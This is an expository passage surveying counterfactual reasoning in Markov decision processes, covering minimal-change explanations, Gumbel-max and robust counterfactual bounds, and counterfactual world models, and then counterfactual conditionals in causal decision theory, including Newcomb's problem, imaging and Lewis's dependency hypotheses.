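Other explanations change the plan and leave the planning problem as it is. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2023) starts with a sequence of actions that leads to some outcome and defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest sequence that leads to the opposite outcome. For example, suppose a robot picks up a sturdy object and drops it, and the object does not break. The explanation is a sequence in which the robot rapidly cools the object before dropping it, so that it becomes fragile and breaks.

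Here too, the result depends on what "closest" means. One of Belle's measures is the difference in length between the original plan and the alternative. Suppose a robot picks up a glass object, drops it and repairs it. Belle explains how the object could have ended up broken by giving the same sequence without the repair. But if the robot picked the broken object up again instead of repairing it, the object would also stay broken and the sequence would be as long as the original, so by length alone this odder explanation is closer. Belle also considers the number of facts that each sequence involves, and a combination of both measures.

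Belle's framework can also change what the agent knows. Suppose a robot drops an object and it breaks, but the robot does not realise this because it does not know that the object is glass. The explanation can be the missing fact that the object is glass, or an extra action that checks the material. Either one corrects only the robot's beliefs, and the object still breaks.

Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest change to a policy that brings the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. Their example is an impatient client who applies for a loan. The client makes a mistake on the form 5 percent of the time and then always ends up quitting. The bank grants half of the correct applications at once and sends back the rest for more work. The client quits at that point with probability 0.7, and the bank rejects 20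 percent of the applications that the client resubmits. The chance of ending without a loan is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411.

The client wants the chance of failure to be at most 0.2. The closest policy that meets this limit changes only one decision. It lowers the probability of quitting from 0.7 to 0.14 after the application comes back, which makes the chance of failure about 0.198. The measure of closeness adds the number of states in which the policy changes, the average change and the largest change.

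The bank's procedure stays the same throughout. If the procedure changed instead and the client stayed as impatient as before, the bank would have to grant about 79 percent of correct applications at once, up from 50 percent, to reach the same target. Whether to change the policy or the world depends on who is asking, since the client controls the policy and the bank controls the world.

Kobialka and colleagues computed such policies in about a second on average for models of real loan applications, but every non-trivial case timed out on models built from at least half of a set of music-streaming sessions. Their method also can't help when no policy is good enough, just as no alternative sequence of actions can help the stranded driver. In those cases, only changing the problem can help.

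*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) applies the least-change criterion to an episode that has already happened. If the total reward was too low, the method finds the fewest changes to the agent's actions that would have raised the expected total to a chosen threshold, even under the least favourable possible dynamics. If the episode went well, a reversed version identifies the actions responsible by finding the fewest changes that would have brought the expected total below the threshold, even under the most favourable possible dynamics.

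## What would have happened in this very episode

Finding the fewest changes that would have rescued a failed episode requires knowing how the episode would have gone after each change. A retrospective counterfactual describes such an outcome, with the underlying noise held fixed. Most episodes reveal only part of that noise, so the outcome can usually be given only as a probability.

These questions matter most when nobody can run the episode again. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that a malpractice claim depends on showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach of the standard of care.

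### Infer, change, predict

Pearl's procedure has three steps: inferring the noise from what happened (abduction), making the change (action), and computing the result with the inferred noise (prediction). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the use of this procedure on whole trajectories to a 2019 paper by Buesing and colleagues.

Suppose a robot must get through two doors in a row to reach an office, and has time for two pushes. A gentle push opens a door with probability 0.3 and a hard push with probability 0.8. The state is the number of doors the robot has passed. A structural causal model also needs an equation that determines whether a push succeeds. Let a draught press against the doors with strength U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently for each push. A gentle push works if U is at most 0.3, and a hard push if U is at most 0.8.

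Yesterday the robot pushed gently twice. The first push failed and the second opened the first door, so the robot ended up between the doors. Would it have reached the office if it had pushed hard both times?

1. Infer the noise. The first push failed, so the first draught was between 0.3 and 1. The second push worked, so the second draught was at most 0.3.
2. Make the change. Replace both gentle pushes with hard ones.
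3. Predict. The first hard push works if the draught was at most 0.8, which has a probability of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The robot then meets the second draught at the second door. That draught was weak enough for a gentle push, so a hard push is sure to work.

The answer is 71 percent. Before the episode, the chance of reaching the office with two hard pushes was 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). The prediction also assumes that the second draught would have been the same at a different door.

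### Why the transition probabilities are not enough

In another model, a latch replaces the draught. A gentle push still works if U is at most 0.3, but a hard push works if U is at least 0.2, because it jams a looser latch. The probabilities of success are still 0.3 and 0.8, so the transition function is the same.

This model gives a different answer about yesterday. The first U was above 0.3, so a hard push would certainly have worked. The second U was between 0 and 0.3, and a hard push would have worked only if it was in the top third of that range, so the chance of reaching the office is 33 percent. In a third model, gentle and hard pushes depend on separate noise, so we can't learn anything about hard pushes from yesterday's.

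| Model | First hard push works | Second hard push works | Robot reaches the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draught | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Separate noise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Latch | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the noise is new for every push, no experiment that consists of pushing the doors can show which model is right. The robot cannot push the same door gently and hard at the same moment, and repeated separate pushes reveal only the success rate of each kind of push. Somebody who took the door apart might find a latch, but they would be learning about the mechanism, not the transition probabilities.

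The models agree on averages. In both, gentle pushes work 30 percent of the time and hard pushes work 80 percent of the time. In the draught model, a hard push would have worked in all the cases where a gentle push worked and in 71 percent of the others. In the latch model, it would have worked in a third of the cases where a gentle push worked and in all the others. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that averaging the counterfactual rewards of a new policy over all observed episodes gives the policy's ordinary expected reward. The choice of model affects only which episodes the new policy would have improved.

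### The Gumbel-max model

When there are only two outcomes, researchers often choose a model by assuming monotonicity. This means that an action that makes an outcome more likely never prevents it in a case where the other action would have produced it. This assumption selects the draught model. Oberst and Sontag knew of no equivalent for three or more outcomes, so they proposed one called counterfactual stability.

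Their example has four outcomes. Under the action taken, these have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second outcome occurs. Under another action, the probabilities would have been 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One way to model the noise is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one outcome's probability, and pick a random point. If the segments are in numerical order, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same point under the other action gives the third outcome. If the third and fourth segments swap places, it gives the fourth. The first answer is strange, because the other action makes the third outcome less likely and leaves the second as likely as before.

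Counterfactual stability rules it out. Let pᵢ be the probability of the observed outcome i, pⱼ that of another outcome j, and p′ᵢ and p′ⱼ their probabilities under the alternative action. If

p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ,

then j would not have happened instead of i. In the example the ratio is 1 for the second outcome, 0.83 for the third and 2.5 for the fourth, so only the fourth could have replaced the second.

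The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j the score log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the outcome's probability and gⱼ is a random bonus from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The outcome with the highest score occurs. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, one draws bonuses consistent with the observed outcome, keeps them, and recomputes the scores with the new probabilities. In the example, the second outcome would have occurred again with probability 0.77 and the fourth with probability 0.23.

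The model's advantage is that it needs only the transition probabilities, so one can add it afterwards to any MDP with finitely many states and generate whole alternative trajectories. But as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge, the data give no reason to prefer it to other models with the same probabilities.

The answer also depends on what counts as an outcome. In an MDP the outcome is normally the next state, and yesterday's second push left the robot between the doors. Under the Gumbel-max model, this makes it more likely that the robot would have ended that step between the doors in the alternative episode too. If it had already passed the first door, that would mean the second door had stayed shut. The model therefore lowers the chance of opening the second door from 0.8 to 0.55, even though the actual second push worked, and the robot reaches the office with probability 0.39. If the outcomes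 are "opens" and "stays shut" instead, the same model gives a probability of 0.71 for reaching the office.

Oberst and Sontag used their method to look for mistakes in a policy for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients under a good policy and hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. They learned an MDP and a new policy from the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods indicated that the new policy was better than the old one, but it was worse. The average over counterfactual trajectories was just as misleading, because it relied on the same faulty MDP.

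The individual trajectories were more useful. About 10 percent of the patients had died but were predicted by the model to have most likely been discharged under the new policy. A doctor could check these patients' records. In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the model could not detect glucose levels.

### When the observed path stops mattering

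The further an alternative trajectory departs from the real one, the less we may be able to infer about it from what happened. Suppose a robot drove down the left corridor and we ask what would have happened in the right one. The two routes share no positions, and the Gumbel-max model attaches its noise to the next position, so we can't infer the noise on the right from events on the left. Once the routes split, the counterfactual is just an ordinary prediction about a robot in the right corridor.

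Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the Gumbel-max model has this problem, which had gone unnoticed. They measure the observed path's influence by comparing the counterfactual probabilities with the ordinary ones. Their algorithm builds a model in which the observed path keeps influencing the alternative one, then finds the best policy within that model. Requiring stronger influence can exclude better policies, but in their experiments optimal or nearly optimal ones often remained available.

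A path that fails the requirement may still be a good one. If the right corridor is usually quicker, that is a reason to take it, even though yesterday's episode provides no evidence about how taking it would have gone that day. The loss of influence also depends on the causal model. A draught blowing through both corridors would connect them, but a model with separate noise for each position omits the draught.

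### Bounds over all compatible models

One can also work out the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives, instead of choosing one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) treats each possible value of the noise as a list that specifies the next state for every state and action. A causal model assigns probabilities to these lists, and it is compatible if the probabilities add up to the MDP's transition function. The two-door problem has three states and two actions, so there are 3⁶, or 729, lists. With 20 states and five actions there are 20¹⁰⁰, far too many to search. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give the exact bounds without a search.

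Without further assumptions the bounds can be wide, and for the two doors they are 24 and 100 percent. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the observed next state is at least as likely as usual in the alternative episode, and any state that could have followed but did not is no more likely than usual.

The reason for the second condition, counterfactual monotonicity, is an example in which stability alone gives a questionable result. From state 0, the agent moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it is observed moving to state 1. Had it started in state 1, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. The observation gives no reason to favour either state, but the Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. The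 model gives each possible next state a partly random score and picks the highest. Since states 0 and 2 both scored lower than state 1, their scores can vary less, and state 0 is less likely to overcome state 2's advantage. Counterfactual monotonicity keeps the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6.

Together, the conditions narrow the range for the two doors to between 24 and 64 percent. This excludes the draught model's 71 percent, because under these conditions the robot's observed position between the doors cannot become less likely. The conditions are therefore not harmless in every application. Lally and colleagues also give formulas for stability alone and for neither condition.

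They used the bounds to look for the policy with the best worst-case reward. They compared it with the policy that is best under the Gumbel-max model, using 100 observed paths in each environment. The parameter p controls how predictable the grid world is.

| Environment | Average width of the probability bounds | Worst-case value, robust policy | Worst-case value, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|
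| Grid world, p = 0.9 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, p = 0.4 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |

The robust policy maximises the worst case, so it must do at least as well on this measure, and the interesting result is the size of the gap. The gap was small in the predictable grid world, where the bounds were narrow, and much larger in the other two cases. But the Gumbel-max policy had the higher average reward for a sepsis episode that had ended in catastrophe, although neither policy reliably improved on the real outcome. The formulas were faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model, taking 0.3 seconds instead of about 55 in the unpredictable grid world and 11 minutes instead of 49 for sepsis.

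All of this assumes the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* also derives bounds for the Gumbel-max model when each probability is known only to lie within some interval. Repeating the observed action in the observed state still gives the observed result with certainty, so this uncertainty matters only for other states or actions.

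### Hindsight in learned world models

Here, a world model is a learned program that predicts the consequences of actions, often from images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a model can predict a plausible future for each of two actions and still fail as a counterfactual model if hidden background conditions differ between the two futures.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes a simple remedy for many physical systems. Its main example is a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. Suppose an ordinary world model predicts that one heading takes the boat 10 metres east and another takes it 10 metres north. The boat takes the first and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres south. The 3 metres are the current's contribution, so the other heading would have taken the boat 7 metres north. In general,

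counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken.

This rule is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance add up. If they act as separate forces, it is approximately right over a short time, because each needs time to alter the other's effect. The rule fails when the disturbance scales the command. Suppose a motor delivers 75 percent of the commanded movement on average but only 50 percent today. A command of 10 should have produced 7.5 but produced 5. For a command of 20, the rule subtracts that shortfall of 2.5 from the expected 15 and predicts 12.5, but the motor would have delivered 10.

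The experiments used simulated systems, including a robot hand, a ball and cup, and an underwater vehicle. The world models were joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a compact numerical description of the next image instead of its pixels. They were trained only on ordinary episodes, with one action and one outcome each. On four systems, the unmodified models explained 38 to 46 percent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, and the correction raised this to 86 to 96 percent. A predictor given the simulator and its full state, but not the outcome, explained about half. The advantage disappeared when the observed outcomes came from other events with different disturbances, so the correction depends on information about the particular event.

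In the hindsight planning test, a planner received the outcome of one action and a goal that a different action would have reached under the same disturbance. It chose a new action, and the simulator replayed the event with it. Planners using the counterfactual model reached the goal in 35 to 69 percent of events, depending on the system and the image encoder. A planner that had access to the simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14 to 23 percent, and one that also had access to the disturbance succeeded every time.

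The test measures how well a planner can correct a past decision. Such a correction helps with planning ahead only if the same disturbance is still there. When one fault lasted for three moves, the correction raised success rates from 4–25 percent to 11–51 percent. When every move had a new disturbance, the change in success ranged from −4 to +6 percentage points. With no disturbances, the correction lowered success by 4 to 15 points.

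The best action in hindsight can therefore be the wrong one to plan. In one of Lally and colleagues' small examples, the first of two actions is better in general but has a 10 percent chance of leaving the agent where it started with no reward. If that happened, the second action would have been better in that episode. The agent should still take the first action if it faces the same choice again with new noise.

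### Using hindsight to learn a policy

Hindsight can also improve future decisions by making it easier to learn from experience. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study agents that become more likely to repeat an action if it led to a higher return than some baseline. But a high return may only reflect good luck. A common remedy is to simulate other attempts from the same situation and use their average return as the baseline, but their luck can differ from the real attempt's. Kim and colleagues instead use counterfactual attempts with the same luck as the real one, so that more of the difference in return comes from the actions.

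Here it doesn't matter that the transition probabilities don't determine the causal model. Kim and colleagues prove that with exact counterfactuals from any compatible model, the method pushes the policy in the right direction on average. The choice of model affects only how much individual updates vary. The method is guaranteed to reduce this variation if luck's effect on returns is large enough compared with the interaction between luck and actions.

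They tested it on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. They trained an image-generating world model on ordinary play. To get a counterfactual, they inferred the model's internal noise from an observed image, then generated a new image from that noise with a different action. The new images kept the obstacles mostly in place.

Over 15 training runs, agents that learned with these counterfactuals hit 3.8 percent of obstacles on average. Agents that learned from newly imagined futures hit 7.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 14.1, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the difference. The average survival times were closer, at 109 and 97.5, with standard deviations of 19 and 28. This suggests that the method makes learning more dependable. The finished policy chooses its actions from the current image, so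 the result is not evidence that the agent plans with counterfactuals when it plays.

### Changing the setting instead of the action

The same three steps apply when the setting changes and the agent stays the same. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses two identical rooms, each with a red and a green pill. One of two gates opens at random, and the agent goes in and takes a pill. An analyst sees an unknown agent take the red pill and asks what it would have taken if the other gate had opened.

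With access to the agent and a simulator, the analyst could rerun the episode with the other gate open. Déletang and colleagues consider an analyst who has only the one observation. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and gave the unknown agent an equal chance of being either type. After it takes a red pill, the probability that it is the red type is 0.996. Since each type takes its preferred pill 99.6 percent of the time, the probability that it would have taken red in the other room is

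0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992.

The agent's unknown type serves as the noise here. The analyst infers the type, changes the gate and predicts what this particular agent would choose. A Counterfactual MDP also changes the setting, but it is used to find the best policy for the new setting.

The high figure depends on which agents the analyst considers possible. Suppose a third type, equally likely at the start, takes red in the observed room and green in the other. The observation fits this type as well as it fits the red type, so the figure drops to about 50 percent. Déletang and colleagues accept that no one can make a meaningful claim about the agent's counterfactual behaviour without a suitable reference population.

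### Environments that look the same to every agent

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines a term that captures the difference between transition probabilities and counterfactuals. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. Two POMDPs are equivalent if no agent could tell them apart by acting and observing. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents, for whom every chance event turns out the same way, could not tell them apart even by sharing what they did and observed.

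Armstrong's example resembles the two buildings in which a caretaker's coin toss decides which doors to unlock. In both of his environments, an agent chooses once between two actions, and each action leads to one of two results with equal probability. In the first environment, a separate coin toss settles the result of each action. In the second, a hidden starting state settles both, so either both actions would lead to their first result or both would lead to their second. The environments are equivalent because each action has the same probabilities in both. They are not counterfactually equivalent, because if two agents took different actions under the same chance events, one could get a first result and the other a second result only in the environment with separate coin tosses.

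Armstrong also proves that for any fixed number of turns, every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent to one in which nothing is random except the starting state. The starting state contains a predetermined list of what every action would lead to in every state on every turn, much like the lists Lally and colleagues use. An agent that knows the rules of such a POMDP can learn only about the starting state, and a retrospective counterfactual means rerunning the episode from the same starting state with different actions.

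The definition gives each POMDP a single set of counterfactuals by assuming that chance events in different states, and for different actions, are independent. For the two doors, this assumption gives 64 percent, the same as the model with separate noise. A designer who thinks the draught or the latch matters has to add the draught's strength or the latch's looseness to the hidden state.

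## Counterfactual conditionals in causal decision theory

Replaying an episode requires a model that specifies how each result depends on the action and the noise. But people often agree about what would have happened even when they have no such model. Stalnaker (1968) and Lewis (1973) published general theories of what makes counterfactual statements true, and the first version of causal decision theory relied on Stalnaker's.

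### The closest worlds

Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories of counterfactuals both use possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything could be. The more a world resembles the actual world, the closer it is to it. The counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be the case", written A □→ C, is true if C holds in the closest worlds where A holds. Lewis notes in *Ordering Semantics* that the two theories share this condition, at least when the number of worlds is finite.

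Adding a detail to the "if" clause of a counterfactual can change whether the counterfactual is true. In the closest worlds where somebody strikes Goodman's match, the match is dry and the room contains oxygen, so the match lights. The closest worlds where somebody strikes it in a room without oxygen are farther from the actual world, and in them the match does not light.

Stalnaker's original theory assumes that there is always exactly one closest world in which A holds. Lewis allows ties and cases with no closest world. For example, if a corridor is ten metres long, there is no closest world in which it is longer, because a world where it is 10.1 metres long is closer than one where it is 11 metres, one where it is 10.01 metres is closer still, and so on without end. Lewis therefore counts A □→ C as true if some world with both A and C is closer than every world with A but without C.

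Ties between equally close worlds matter for decisions. If there is a single closest A-world, C is either true or false in it, so either A □→ C or A □→ not-C is true, a principle called conditional excluded middle. Quine's example against it concerns two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. A world where both are Italian seems no further away than one where both are French. For Lewis, "if they had been compatriots, they would have been Italian" and "if they had been compatriots, they would not have been Italian" are then both false. In a later version of his theory, Stalnaker considers every way of breaking the tie and counts a statement as determinately true only if it is true on all of them. Neither counterfactual about the composers is determinately true, but the Stalnaker account still makes "one or the other is true" determinately true.

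Lewis at first explained closeness as overall similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles and never pressed it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is far more similar to ours than a world devastated by war. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking kinds of similarity. An exact match of particular facts over a large stretch of history counts for a lot, and approximate resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the closest worlds usually share our history until shortly before the supposed event.

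Even this ranking has counterexamples. You decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true, but that requires holding fixed the result of the toss, which came after you declined. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. A structural causal model gives this verdict because betting does not influence the toss and the noise stays the same.

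### Newcomb's problem

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, start from the idea that somebody facing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each available act. Since people rarely know the answer, the value of an act A is an average over its possible outcomes O, weighted by the probabilities of counterfactuals:

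U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) V(O),

where V(O) measures how much the agent values O. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities instead:

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) V(O).

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two formulas disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

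| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. For EDT,

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

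The predictor does not have to be this good. By the same calculation, one box is better whenever the accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

For causal decision theory (CDT), let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the closed box. The choice cannot change what the predictor did earlier, so "if I took one box, the million would be there" has probability p, and so does "if I took both, the million would be there". Hence

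U(one box) = 1,000,000p
U(two boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever p is.

The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already settled when the agent chooses. If the closed box contains the million, taking both gets the agent $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see into the closed box would recommend taking both in either case. Leaving the $1,000 behind is evidence that the million is there, but it does not affect whether it is.

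The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If the predictor never errs, the choice seems to be between those two amounts. Causal decision theorists reply that the game rewards irrationality, and that even somebody who has just won $1 million would have won $1,000 more by taking both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can accept that it would be rational, before the prediction, to become the kind of person who takes one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational.

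Both sides can agree that people who take one box do better on average, and that each of those people would have got more by taking both. They disagree about which comparison should guide a choice.

The causal answer is more intuitive in medical versions of the problem. Suppose a gene causes both a craving for chocolate and migraines, and chocolate itself is harmless. Eating chocolate is evidence of having the gene, but giving it up would not prevent migraines. Ellery Eells argued that EDT gives the right advice here too, because someone who notices the craving already has that evidence, and eating the chocolate adds nothing to it. He applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem and concluded that EDT also favours taking both boxes. But his argument requires agents to know enough about their own inclinations. If the predictor can foresee a choice better than the agent can by introspection,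 the choice is still evidence about the prediction.

### Choosing the right counterfactual

The calculation for CDT assumed that the forecast would have been the same whatever the agent did. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, rejects this assumption. Dorst argues that an agent who trusts the predictor must believe it is right in most nearby worlds, not just by luck in this one. If it is right in all of them, the closed box contains a million in the closest world where the agent takes one box, and is empty in the closest world where the agent takes both. On a scale where the four payoffs are worth 0, 10, 100 and 101, Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives 100 for one box and 10 for two, so their version of CDT would agree with EDT.

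The argument here largely depends on the step from "most" to "all". The predictor could be right in 99 percent of nearby worlds and still be wrong in the closest world where the agent chooses differently. Under Lewis's 1979 ranking, the predictor should be wrong in that world, because it matches ours until just before the choice and so contains the same forecast.

Dorst also gives an example without a predictor. Suppose that today is my only chance to visit the zoo. If I go, it was true a year ago that I was one year away from going, and if I stay home, it was not. This fact about the past depends counterfactually on my choice, although I cannot influence the past. Lewis's theory avoids the problem by considering only occurrences that are separate from the choice, and a description of last year in terms of today's visit is not separate from the visit.

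In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow replies to Hedden's claim that the two theories differ. Gallow accepts that counterfactuals have more than one reading. If someone in Newcomb's problem took both boxes and found $1,000, we can tell them "if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would be a millionaire", or "if you had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take both, and you would have nothing". Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice influences.

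The blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories* argues against formulating CDT with counterfactuals. In its example, you would like to go for a walk, but only if it is not raining, and it is raining heavily. "If I went for a walk, it would not be raining" has a reading on which it is true, because you only walk in dry weather. On that reading, Gibbard and Harper's formula would make a walk look like a good idea. The formula therefore works only if one already knows which facts the choice influences.

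Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, suggests that the problem comes from using conditionals with "would". In Cantwell's view, conditionals with "will" concern only futures that are still possible, all of which share the actual past. "If I take one box, I will get a million" is then true if the million is already in the box and false if it is not.

### Imaging

Another difficulty arises if several worlds can be equally close. Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you took it, you would lose either $99 or $100. But if nothing determines how an untossed coin would have landed, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" may both be false. Both then have probability 0, so the bet has a value of 0, the same as refusing it.

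Cantwell points out that the result also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. "I would lose $99 or $100" is true, so treating this as a single outcome gives a value of nearly −100.

Imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976, avoids probabilities of conditionals. As Schwarz describes it, to image on a proposition A, one moves the probability of each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true. Suppose that the staff of an office always push a door when it is unlocked, and sometimes push it by mistake when it is locked. On a given day, the door is either unlocked and pushed, locked and pushed, or locked and not pushed.

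| World | Original probability | Conditioned on a push | Imaged on a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, unlocked | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Push, locked | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| No push, locked | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning removes the world without a push and scales up the probabilities of the other two, keeping their ratio at three to one, so the probability that the door is unlocked rises from 0.3 to 0.75. Imaging moves the removed world's entire probability of 0.6 to the closest world with a push, where the door is still locked, so the probability that it is unlocked stays at 0.3. Conditioning is right for someone who hears that a member of staff pushed the door, while imaging is right for someone who wonders what would happen if they pushed it themselves.

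In a more general form due to Peter Gärdenfors, the probability of one world can be divided among several others. For the coin, half could go to a world where it lands heads and half to one where it lands tails. The bet is then worth −$99.50, as it should be. Howard Sobel and James Joyce based versions of CDT on imaging. In their versions, one images on an act and then takes the average value of the worlds:

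U(A) = Σ P_A(W) V(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W after imaging on A.

### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's own version of CDT, published in 1981, uses neither probabilities of conditionals nor imaging. A dependency hypothesis K specifies, as fully as possible, how the things the agent cares about depend on its present acts and how they do not. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, and its act does not influence which one is. The expected utility of an act is

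U(A) = Σ P(K) V(A and K).

In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, taking only the closed box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. Under the second, taking only the closed box would yield nothing and taking both would yield $1,000. If the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $500,000 and taking both has an expected value of $501,000.

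The same notation shows how little separates the two theories. EDT can also divide an act's value among dependency hypotheses, but weights each by its probability given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) V(A and K).

Evidential decision theory differs from causal decision theory only in weighting each hypothesis K by P(K | A) instead of P(K). The two theories therefore agree whenever the act A provides no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

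Lewis preferred dependency hypotheses to plain conditionals partly because he did not think there was always a fact about what the outcome of an act would be, though he did think there was a fact about its chances. A dependency hypothesis can specify that if you took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half, which again gives −$99.50. If the coin may be bent, the chance of heads could be 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.7 under another, and the agent would divide their credence between the two.

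Lewis also wanted a formula that causal decision theorists could share while disagreeing about causation. Brian Skyrms, for instance, distrusted counterfactuals and took dependency hypotheses to describe the factors outside the agent's influence. Lewis himself proposed, more tentatively, that a dependency hypothesis is a set of counterfactuals, one for each act, that state what the chances would be if the agent performed that act. Gallow shows that the formulas of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce all give the same values if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have and some technical conditions hold.

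Moving from outcomes to chances does not entirely remove the problem of ties. As Cantwell notes, the chance of an outcome might be 0.4 in one of the closest worlds and 0.5 in another. Joyce asked what chance a child you never had would have had of becoming a dentist, and thought the question had no answer. Lewis also had misgivings about this, but set the matter aside until somebody could produce a case that required resolving it. Few practical decisions seem likely to require this, because a planner that can't assign a single value to a chance can still spread its probability over several values.

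### Interventions

Pearl's do-operator also supports taking both boxes, given the usual causal diagram for Newcomb's problem. The agent's character influences both the forecast and the choice, and the forecast determines what is in the closed box. Setting the choice replaces the mechanism that leads from character to choice but does not change the forecast, so the probability of the million stays at p.

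An agent that played the game many times and learned from its winnings would instead conclude that taking one box was better, because it would average about $990,000 when it took one box and $11,000 when it took both. In most tasks an agent's own experience reveals the effects of its actions, but it does not here because the agent's character is a common cause of its choices and its winnings.

In a structural causal model, the various formulas are different ways of doing the same calculation. Given a value of the noise, the equations determine what each act would lead to, so each value yields a dependency hypothesis. The closest world in which the agent acts differently is the one with the same noise and a different act. Averaging over the noise gives the probabilities under the do-operator.

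The causal model has the advantage that its arrows determine what to hold fixed, whereas closeness leaves this partly to judgement. But someone has to supply the equations, and philosophers dispute whether their meaning can be explained without counterfactuals. Most versions also handle only simple "if" clauses. For example, "if the robot had gone left or right" needs extra rules because it does not specify which way to set the robot's direction.

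### Transition functions as dependency hypotheses

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, an act and a dependency hypothesis together determine an outcome. Similarly, the transition function of an MDP, together with a policy and a starting state, determines the probability of every course of events. A full dependency hypothesis K would have to include the starting state and whatever determines the rewards, as well as the transition function. If the agent knows the first two, its uncertainty about K reduces to uncertainty about the configuration θ.

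Let J(θ, π) be the expected return of policy π in configuration θ. A planner that follows Lewis's formula then solves

max over π of Σ P(θ) J(θ, π),

while the solver of a Counterfactual MDP looks for

max over θ and π of J(θ, π) − C(θ).

The causal planner averages over configurations because it cannot influence which one is actual, whereas the solver of a Counterfactual MDP chooses a configuration and incurs a penalty for that choice.

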